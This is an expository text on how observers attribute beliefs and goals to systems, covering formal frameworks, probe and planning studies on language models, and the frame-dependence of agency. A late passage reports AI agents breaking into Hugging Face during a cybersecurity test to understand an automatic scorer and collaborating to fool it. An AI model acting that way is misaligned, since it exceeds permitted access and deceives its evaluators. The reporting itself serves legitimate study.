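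In a small example, an experimenter tosses a coin each round to decide whether to put cheese on the left or the right. A smell then reaches a robot mouse from one side, which is the side with the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse has two internal states. A smell from the left puts it in state L, in which it goes left, and a smell from the right puts it in state R, in which it goes right.

Suppose the observer's POMDP matches this set-up and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. When a smell comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 that the cheese is on the left. The observer therefore maps L to "80% left" and R to "80% right". In L, going left has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right has 0.2, so the mouse's actions are optimal and the interpretation is consistent.

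This mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. It never chooses badly, and misses only when its sense of smell misleads it. A mouse that smells perfectly but chooses badly one time in five would have the same success rate, for a different reason.

Other interpretations of the two-state mouse also pass the test, though not every one does:

| Attributed beliefs about the world | Attributed goal | Consistent? |
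|---|---|---|
| New position each round, smell correct 80% of the time | Reach cheese | Yes |
| New position each round, smell correct 60% of the time | Reach cheese | Yes |
| New position each round, smell correct 20% of the time | Avoid cheese | Yes |
| New position each round, smell correct 80% of the time | Avoid cheese | No |
| Cheese never moves, smell correct 80% of the time | Reach cheese | No |

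The fourth interpretation fails because a mouse with those beliefs should go away from the smell. The last one fails because the mouse has too little memory. If the cheese never moved, a second smell from the left should raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.94, but the mouse is still in state L, and the map assigns only one belief to each state. An observer who knows that the mouse has only two states can therefore rule out this interpretation without watching the mouse move.

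The cheese-hater appears again in the third row, this time with a good planner but a false belief about smells. The belief doesn't have to be true because, as Biehl and Virgo stress, whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine and not on its actual surroundings.

Biehl and Virgo present their test as an alternative to comparing predictions. For Dennett, and for Orseau and colleagues, a goal has to help predict behaviour when compared with a mechanistic description. Someone who knows how the two-state mouse works can already predict every move from the smell, so attributing a goal to it doesn't improve their predictions. Biehl and Virgo assume this complete knowledge of the mechanism and then check whether beliefs and goals fit it. Dennett's Martians could therefore apply the test to humans and keep all their calculations, at least if humans updated their beliefs exactly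 as Bayes' rule requires.

A system that only approximates Bayes' rule fails that requirement, however intelligent it is, and Biehl and Virgo leave such systems out. They do show that some less trivial machines meet it. In one, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of two hidden states, and the machine switches from one action to the other when the number reaches 0.1188. They propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent, which would make the two-state mouse part of at least three different agents.

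### Combining beliefs and goals

The two-state mouse can want cheese or want to avoid it, depending on what it believes about smells. McGregor, timorl and Virgo therefore attribute beliefs and goals together. Their *teleo-environment* is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensory inputs and sometimes produces a "success" signal that the system can't see. The environment represents the system's beliefs, and the signal represents its goal. An attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to achieve success at least once.

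McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, but unlike Biehl and Virgo, they don't use its internal states. Every policy has at least one permissible attribution. For example, all policies do equally well in an environment where success never happens, just as they do under Ng and Russell's zero reward.

Under a stronger attribution, the system's policy would be the *only* optimal one. The trivial attributions that McGregor and colleagues found for deterministic policies, which never choose at random, meet this standard. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that only deterministic policies have such attributions. For a deterministic policy, they construct an environment that gives the system a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as it does exactly what the policy dictates. After any other action, success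 becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that would first depart from it at the third step has only three chances, so it fails with probability 1/64.

If a policy sometimes chooses at random, all its random choices could be made in advance, so it is an average of deterministic policies. At least one of those must do as well as the average, so the random policy is never the only best one. For a mouse that misses the cheese on every fifth trial, there is a goal that makes its behaviour the only best policy, but there is no such goal for a mouse that misses at random 20% of the time. This seems the wrong way to divide goal-directed systems from others, and McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour has no special feature by which an observer could recognise an agent.

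In standard decision theory, by comparison, an observer who knows all of an agent's preferences can usually determine its utility function up to a choice of units. McGregor and colleagues' observer knows only what the system does, and the attributions that fit can be completely different from one another. The framework also gives no way to rank them, so "believes that any other move would be fatal" is as acceptable as "wants the cheese".

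### Acting as if the goal is still unmet

A system's beliefs should change as it learns, so a good attribution should still fit at the next step. McGregor and colleagues prove that it always will if the observer updates it using what they call *value-laden filtering*. The observer conditions on what the system did and sensed, as Bayes' rule requires, and also on the assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has.

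For example, a castaway might want at least one ship to know where she is. She sends a radio message that has a 90% chance of getting through, but she can't receive a reply. If it got through, a ship is waiting off the north beach and would see a fire there. If it didn't, the only ships pass to the south. She has wood for one fire. She should light it on the south beach, because a fire in the north could only alert a ship that already knows where she is.

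One observer might infer from this choice that she was sure the message had failed. Another might infer that she thinks it probably got through but sees no value in succeeding twice. Both attributions are permissible. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always make the second kind of attribution by replacing the original goal with one that can succeed only once, and can then update the attributed beliefs by ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The castaway's apparent beliefs therefore depend on how the observer describes her goal.

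### Limited memory

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so they may not be optimal for any interesting goal. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a policy only with others the system could follow. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed any.

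A driver with no memory wants to turn off at the second exit on a road. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, his chance of leaving at the second is (1 − p) × p, which reaches its maximum of 25% when p is 1/2. His only optimal policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit. This shows that a limited system can have a goal for which random behaviour is the only optimal policy.

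But the attributed belief no longer updates properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, his updated belief should be that the next exit is the right one, and he should be certain to turn off there, but he still tosses a coin. The updating rule is guaranteed to work if the system could also switch from any of its possible policies to any other after any particular history. A driver with no memory can't do this, because he can't tell when to switch.

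The observer also has to decide what the system is capable of. If the driver has no memory, tossing a coin is the best he can do to reach the second exit. If he has a normal memory, it is either a poor attempt to reach that exit or a sign that he wants something else. The observer is again choosing a planner, although here examining the driver's brain might settle the choice.

Because the framework describes only behaviour, it also can't distinguish different forms of the same belief. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a person believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but has no belief that squaring this number gives 49. Both beliefs would describe the same state of the jar. The difference would show up in how the person processes information, such as how long they take to answer a question or what mistakes they make.

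### The test cases

The rock in the pipe has only one possible output, which is to do nothing, so in both frameworks it is optimal for every goal, including letting the water through. The same is true of the falling stone if the observer treats its path as the only one it could have taken. Neither framework excludes such cases, so an observer who wants to exclude them needs a further requirement, such as Jørgensen and colleagues' condition that an agent's behaviour must differ between settings.

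The thermostat can pass Biehl and Virgo's test in the same way as the two-state mouse, if one of its states represents "probably too cold" and the other "probably warm enough". But the same equations would hold if the hidden states represented the level of water in a tank, which was Dennett's reason for doubting that a simple thermostat has beliefs about heat. Knowing everything about the thermostat's internal states doesn't settle whether they are about heat or water, because that depends on what the thermostat is connected to.

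AlphaGo's policy network doesn't play perfectly, so an observer can't say that it wants to win, fully understands Go and always chooses the best move. The observer has to weaken one of these claims. One option is to treat the network as the best possible player for its size and computing time, but nobody knows whether it is.

After someone swaps the controls of the trained policy, whose weights are frozen, an observer can still say that the policy wants the balloon and believes the controls work as before. If the observer says the policy is certain of this, the movements it now observes have zero probability under that belief. Biehl and Virgo's equation places no condition on inputs with zero probability, so the interpretation remains consistent however long the policy heads the wrong way. If the observer instead says the policy allowed for a small chance of a permanent swap, the policy's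 beliefs should change as evidence accumulates. A frozen policy with no memory of its earlier moves can't update its beliefs this way, so this interpretation fails the test, even though the belief it attributes is more sensible.

### What experiments and internal states can settle

An experiment can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different behaviour in some situation. Moving the cheese shows whether a mouse is seeking the cheese or the square on the right, and Amin and Singh's method can measure how much an optimal mouse likes bread. Letting the medical AI treat the new patients would show what it believes about them, but might also harm them. In such cases, studying the AI's internal model would be safer, and Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason to do so.

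Looking inside a system can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior in every possible situation. Block's lookup table and a person could give the same replies, but only the table stores them in advance. Similarly, a habit that covers every maze might turn out to be a list of turns or a search for cheese. If it is a search, saying that the mouse "ignores rewards" is misleading, because the cheese acts as a reward inside the supposed habit.

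Neither method determines the sign of a reward, which matters, though their failure to determine its units is harmless. An observer can keep claiming that the mouse hates cheese by changing the beliefs or the way of planning they attribute to it. Anyone who rejects that claim needs a principle such as "a system that skilfully brings about an outcome favours that outcome." Almost everyone accepts this principle, so the disagreement rarely comes up, but the principle doesn't follow from any fact about the mouse.

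The mouse's goal is observer-relative in this respect because it depends on the observer's prior. Ines started out a million times more confident in a goal than in a rule, but she changed her mind after thirteen walls because each one favoured the rule. An observer who starts out thinking that the mouse hates cheese and plans backwards will never see anything that favours the alternative, because both explanations give every observation the same probability.

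## What tests on neural networks have shown

An experimenter can look for a neural network's goals in its behaviour, its activations or its weights. Each kind of test requires choices before any data is collected. Testing behaviour requires a candidate goal and a standard for how a system pursuing it would act. Testing activations usually involves training a probe, so the experimenter must decide what the probe should look for, at which layer and at what point in the model's processing, and must find examples with known answers. Testing weights requires many networks whose goals are already known, so the experimenter must first decide what counts as two networks having the same goal.

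### Using the abilities they have

Everitt and colleagues tested the behaviour of eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on four tasks with three to five blocks. Their measure of how fully a model uses its abilities gives random play a score of zero.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
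| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite disruptions | The same, and building |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of these |

The disruptions were random changes to 20% of the model's actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

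Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair makes a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 18 cm. If a model estimates heights well enough to average 17.8 cm but actually averages 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice instead of 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%.

Models often lost points because they took too few measurements. Each reading is typically off by about 10% of the block's height. The average of 16 readings is off by only about 2.5%, and there is no limit on the number of readings. Yet every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built towers that weren't the best possible without taking any more.

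The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain why the models did worse on the larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation that was at least as long, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Failing to see how the parts fitted together doesn't seem to be the main reason either. According to the logs, the models nearly always saw this, although in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

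The scores differ from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built towers almost flawlessly when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said its answer didn't matter.

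These tests date from March and April 2025, and the measure may be of little use for newer models. In a forum post titled *GDM paper*, one reader puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. The reader concludes that the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 until someone finds tasks on which current models fall well short of their abilities. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these were hard to score because they often made up the environment's responses.

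*Just Do It!?* (2025) later tested agents that operate a computer for the opposite fault, "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a task even when it is unsafe or impossible. On average, the agents showed such intentions in 80.8% of cases. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 84.4% of cases but carried them out in only 21.1%. For OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, the figures were 73.3% and 43.3%. The small model therefore ranks as the more blindly goal-directed of the two if the experimenter counts intentions, but not if they count completed actions. The paper attributes the small model's low completion rate to a lack of ability, and so separates ability from goal-directedness, as Everitt and colleagues do.

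### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study in which a model crossed a grid containing a useless key. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

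On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. With no walls, 100% of its moves were optimal, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. One would expect this pattern from a system that is trying to reach the goal but has limited ability.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. They found no significant difference in performance, which is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on quirks of particular layouts. However, if the goals in the original grids already lay in all directions equally often, favouring one direction would help in some grids and hurt in others, and this comparison could miss it.

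When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but 75% of the model's non-optimal moves still took it towards the key. This result is less striking than it looks. About 97% of the moves were optimal, so the 75% figure describes only a few mistakes. Random mistakes might also go towards the key about half the time, because every step on a grid leads either towards it or away from it.

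In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that four-point gap could easily be chance. The two-to-one split between equal paths is less likely to be chance, though the model may already have favoured that side.

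The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Whether this amounts to a goal is debatable. A model with the goal of collecting keys for their own sake should have collected the useless one in far more than 17% of runs. But assuming a small reward for keys might improve an observer's predictions, which would count in favour of attributing the goal under a predictive standard such as MEG's.

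### Reading a map and a plan

Many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour, so Arghal and colleagues also recorded the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned about its move. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of what the model seems to represent.

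A probe with one hidden layer, applied to the model's activations before it began reasoning, identified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, identified 39.1% on the 11 by 11 grids. The choice of probe therefore greatly affects how much information the activations appear to contain. A more powerful probe finds more information, but is also more likely to find information in a form the model can't use.

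The probe located most goals and agents, but its maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as well. Its best prediction was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, where a random guess would be off by about nine. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier activations were more informative about longer plans. Using them, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider plan to the next step.

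Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer plans, because routes through a maze aren't random. A decoder that ignored the activations and always predicted five moves to the right might also beat the 0.1% expected from guessing. The figures for the first move are more convincing, especially since they rose so much after the model had reasoned.

### Judging moves by the model's own map

If a probe can read a model's beliefs, an observer can avoid the circularity that Dennett accepted, which came from inferring beliefs and goals from the same behaviour. The probe can also change how the observer interprets a mistake. If the goal is two squares to the right of the agent on the real grid and the model moves up, the move looks like evidence against the claim that the model is heading for the goal. But if the map decoded by the probe puts the goal above the agent, a goal-directed system with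 that belief would move up too.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the probe's map and compared them with the model's actual moves:

| Squares per side | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the probe's map | Mistakes that were optimal on the probe's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
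| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the grid had matched the probe's map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from the model's faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, some correct moves look like mistakes on the probe's map. On the largest grids, the model makes about 21 mistakes in every hundred moves. About 13 of those look correct on the probe's map, but about 13 correct moves look wrong. On the smallest grids, in every hundred moves, about one mistake looks correct and eight or nine correct moves look wrong. Overall, the real grid predicts the model's moves at least as well as the map that supposedly shows its beliefs. Some mistakes would also look correct on a randomly wrong map, because two of the four moves are often equally good.

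The researchers think the problem is that they reduced a blurred belief to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, more moves were optimal for at least one combination of positions than were optimal on the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes it easier to find a combination that makes any given move optimal.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had different best moves. Copying the activations of any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, both at the part of the input that describes the grid and just before the answer.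 But copying everything the network has computed about a grid is almost the same as giving it that grid as input. The activations contain a rough map that a probe can read, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it to choose moves.

The study left out mazes that the model could only partly see. In early trials with such mazes, both gpt-oss-20b and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and walking into known dead ends. It would have been hard to tell whether a weak goal or a poor memory caused this.

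### Classifying networks by how they were trained

Xu and Rivera had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness from a network's activations without first decoding a map or a plan. To train a classifier, they needed examples of more and less goal-directed networks. There is no agreed list of these, so they used the training method as a proxy for goal-directedness. In reinforcement learning, a *sparse* reward arrives in only a few situations, so a policy that earns it probably has to look further ahead than one that gets a *dense* reward at almost every step.

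They applied this idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems by scoring their predictions of every token, which is a word or part of a word. For other copies, they scored only one or ten random tokens in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations, and tested it on copies trained with a different set of maths problems. The classifier correctly ranked these copies by how many tokens had been scored, from one to ten to all. Its accuracy was above 70% for models trained on every token. Direct preference optimisation gives one training signal per text, and the classifier labelled a model trained this way as sparsely trained about 66% of the time.

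It isn't clear that this difference has much to do with goals. Scoring one randomly chosen token rewards the same predictions, on average, as scoring all of them, but it makes training noisier. The classifier may be detecting that noise or some other side effect of the training method. Xu and Rivera warn that it might have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process.

Another of their tests, in a simulated taxi game, gave clearer reason for caution. They trained classifiers to rate policies for goal-directedness, then changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the policy's rating, but the rating stayed about the same. They count this as evidence against the classifiers, though they also question whether the test used a good definition of incoherence. It is hard to know whether the classifier or the test was at fault without an independent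 way to tell which policies have goals.

### Looking for a task in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups lay in different places. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Both kinds of probe did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

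A simpler explanation is that many different sets of weights do exactly the same thing. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another can multiply by 6 using the weights 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. It can multiply by −6 using 2 and −3, or −2 and 3. No linear probe can correctly sort these four networks by task, although anyone can do so by multiplying the weights together.

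Larger networks have more of these symmetries. Ten units in a hidden layer can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders without changing the network's behaviour, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A probe that takes raw weights has at most 1,000 examples from which to learn to ignore these symmetries. In a linear network, an experimenter could remove the problem by multiplying the layers' weights together, which gives the network's whole function in a standard form. It would be much more surprising if a probe still failed after that.

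Rajcic and Søgaard explain their result by *multiple realisability*, the idea that very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. This makes it hard for a probe to work on networks it wasn't trained on. It matters less when researchers train and use a probe on a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did. Xu and Rivera's method is an intermediate case. Their classifier worked on new copies of Llama-2-7B, which all started from the same weights and probably kept much of the same internal organisation, but they hadn't shown that it would work on other kinds of model. Because the classifier used activations, an experiment on raw weights doesn't directly test it.

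Even a perfect probe may also sometimes be unable to identify the task from a network's weights. If the same line separates both pairs of groups, one network can do both tasks, so two networks could have identical weights after learning different tasks. To find out which task each had learned, someone would have to look at the networks' history.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about goals that depend on the environment. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. A probe of its brain might find "yellow" and nothing about cheese. The mouse will reliably find cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, but it would go to lemons in a maze full of them. An observer who knows only the brain can say that the mouse seeks yellow things, but needs to know about the maze to predict what it will find.

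A probe might also fail to find a goal because the system pursues it without representing it explicitly. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice learned a general task structure and kept track of their progress through it. They take this to mean that the mice don't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. A probe for the reward's location alone could therefore miss how the behaviour is organised.

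These are good reasons not to treat a failed probe as proof that the network has no goal. Studying its internals may still be useful, because an experimenter can also change an internal state and see what happens.

### Plans that change earlier words

Language models write one token at a time, but some of them choose a later word in advance. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line. Altering this representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

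Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that only intervening on a model's internal representations gives good evidence of planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. They therefore require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to write both that word and an earlier context that fits it.

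Their simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". They tried sentences like this on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

To find the plan, the researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features, most of which ideally respond to a single concept. Some features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where the models had failed, "an" became much more likely, but multiplying random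 features didn't help.

A simpler possible explanation was that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, through a learned association between the two words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature again while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect had passed through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

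The evidence for longer plans is weaker. The larger Qwen models completed more than half of a set of couplets with a correct rhyme, and often identified the rhyme ahead of time, but they rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. The interventions on "a" and "an" also had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", which is the models' usual choice, so the plan seems to matter mainly when it requires a different choice.

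Other researchers have adopted similar standards. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires, among other things, that suppressing a feature for a future word removes that word and changes the word the model is about to write. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) combines probes with activation patching in open models with up to 70 billion parameters to find where the planning information is located and whether it moves.

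These experiments come closer than probes do to showing that something inside a network works as a goal, because the representation of an outcome influences the steps that lead to it. The experimenter still has to choose the transcoder and decide which features count as part of the plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, for example, a feature could qualify if the planned word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The outcome is also just one word, usually the word after next. A model could plan this way without any goal that lasts beyond the sentence.

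### Choosing between rival motives

Investigators of a real incident may have to attribute a goal to an AI system without a controlled experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. They might have wanted to steal the answers to the test or to find out how its automatic scorer worked. The evaluation organisation METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the main motive was probably to understand the scorer.

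The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. These showed that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up a shared message board. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. If they had only wanted the answers, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, since they already had them. Wanting to get those answers past the scorer would have given them a reason, and the messages showed that the attack had grown out of joint projects to fool it.

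METR notes that a small fraction of the agents' communication was missing, and that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. But the argument against theft of the answers is based largely on what the agents under study could already do, so it doesn't depend on trusting the reasons they gave.

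## Whether a measure of goal-directedness can or should be observer-independent

Experimenters who look for goals in neural networks must make several choices before collecting data. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable because every measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They take their definition of agency from *Defining Agency* (2009), a paper on cognitive science and robotics in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use it to support nearly the opposite view.

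### The argument for frame-dependence

Under this definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making an independent choice.

The clearest case of observer-dependence is the *boundary* between a system and its environment. Nan Jiang showed that even a learning program's optimal policy can depend on where the observer draws this boundary. Suppose a robot mouse uses a random-number generator and misses the cheese 20% of the time. If the generator is inside the boundary, the mouse's policy is random. If it is outside, the number is one of the mouse's inputs and the policy is a fixed rule, such as "go to the cheese unless the number is above 0.8". By McGregor and colleagues'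 theorem, there is a goal for which the fixed rule is the only optimal policy, but there is no such goal for the random policy.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the *source of action* by comparing a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The energy for the wall's fall came from the ball and its operator, although one could describe falling as the wall's action. Deciding such cases in general requires a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the model includes, as it did for the thermometer and its blueprint.

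The behavior of any system with outputs is consistent with some goal, even if that goal is only a reward of zero everywhere, so the observer needs a principle for ruling out goals like the broken thermostat's. Simplicity, maximum entropy and Dennett's test of usefulness are candidates.

On *adaptation*, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 claim that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The frozen policy, for example, adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

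Agency requires all four conditions at once, so Abel and colleagues conclude that it is relative to a frame too. They call their argument purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or offer a formal proof, though they suspect the materials for a proof already exist.

### How far the argument reaches

A measurement can require a frame and still give the same answer in every frame. To measure a table, someone has to choose a unit and two edges to measure between, but everyone who measures the long side gets the same length once they convert their units. Abel and colleagues make a good case that measuring agency always requires a frame. They make a more limited case that the answer changes with the frame. About the source of action, for example, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different verdicts in some cases.

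The verdict on agency may stay the same across frames even if the verdict on every condition changes. Suppose a thermostat counts as adaptive only if the boundary includes its designers, and as a single individual only if the boundary leaves them out. Each condition then holds in some frame, but no frame satisfies both, so the thermostat is never an agent. If a system meets the other three conditions, however, one disputed condition is enough to change the verdict, as may be the case with the frozen policy.

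Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary. They show that the definition of agency doesn't dictate the choice, but some choices may still be better than others. For example, nothing in nature marks 38°C as the threshold for a fever, but 30°C would be a bad threshold because nearly everyone would count as feverish. Abel and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possibility.

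### Principles for choosing a frame

They don't work out what such a principle would select, but a simple case gives some idea. Suppose a mouse gets 100 chances to find cheese, which is placed on the left or right at random, and finds it every time. One observer tries to explain its choices by a preference for one side, and another by a preference for cheese. The second observer's goal is better judged by predictive power, because it predicts every choice, while the first observer's goal does no better than chance. This comparison is fair because both observers are predicting the same 100 choices, but it wouldn't be if they had divided the mouse's movements into different actions.

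*Description length* has a similar limit. Listing where the cheese was and what the mouse chose takes 200 bits, 100 for each. The rule "the mouse goes to the cheese" takes perhaps 20 bits and replaces the list of choices, which reduces the total to 120. But an observer who never recorded the cheese needs only 100 bits to list the choices, and one who recorded nothing needs none. So description length can help an observer choose between two accounts of the same record, but not decide what to record.

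*Stability under intervention* means preferring goals that still predict behaviour after an experimenter changes something. "It wants the right-hand square" fails this test when the cheese moves, and "it wants to block the pipe" fails for the rock in a wider pipe. No goal survives every intervention, since even a hungry mouse stops finding cheese if it loses its sense of smell, so the observer has to choose a range of interventions. The principle also gives no basis for choosing between the three models of the thermometer, since each correctly predicts the experiments on its own variables.

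These principles rule out many frames but may leave several. Some verdicts hold in every remaining frame. A person walking to a café for lunch is seeking food whether or not the boundary includes the phone with the map, and whether the observer models each step or each street. A falling stone has no goal in any frame that allows Newton's laws as an alternative explanation. This approach risks circularity, because an observer could call a frame unreasonable just because it gives an unwelcome answer. Listing the acceptable frames before taking the measurement would reduce that risk.

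Some apparent differences between frames also disappear on inspection. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They call their account perspectival and give two examples, but neither is clearly observer-relative in the sense used here, since observers who shared all their facts might well agree. In the first example, ants can be agents and so can the anthill. These are different systems, so nobody has to disagree about either. In the second, an atom can be an agent for a physicist who treats it as made of parts, but not for one who treats it as elementary. Both physicists describe the same atom, but the second has only left out its parts and would presumably agree that it has them.

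### Classifying systems by how they process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of a property of the system. Agency could then no longer serve as an objective feature of anything. They also distrust tests of outward behaviour, since the best poker player at a table may still lose to bad luck. They propose to examine how a system transforms its input, and they distinguish three classes:

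| Class | How the system turns input into output | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Scales the input, without memory | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | Electrical resistor |
| II | Transforms the input by a fixed rule, possibly with memory | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | Memristor |
| III | Transforms the input by a rule that changes with its own outputs | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | Neurons whose connections strengthen with use |

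I is the input, R is the output, ε is random error, and α is the gain, which may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. T is the transformation, and G is the rule that updates T. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III isn't enough.

They simulated one device from each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor, and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltage or current it has received. They fed each device a repeating signal and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced two straight lines. The memristor produced a loop because the same voltage gave different currents depending on earlier input, and it retraced that loop every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually moved. When they raised the signal's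 frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, only the adaptive memristor became more sensitive.

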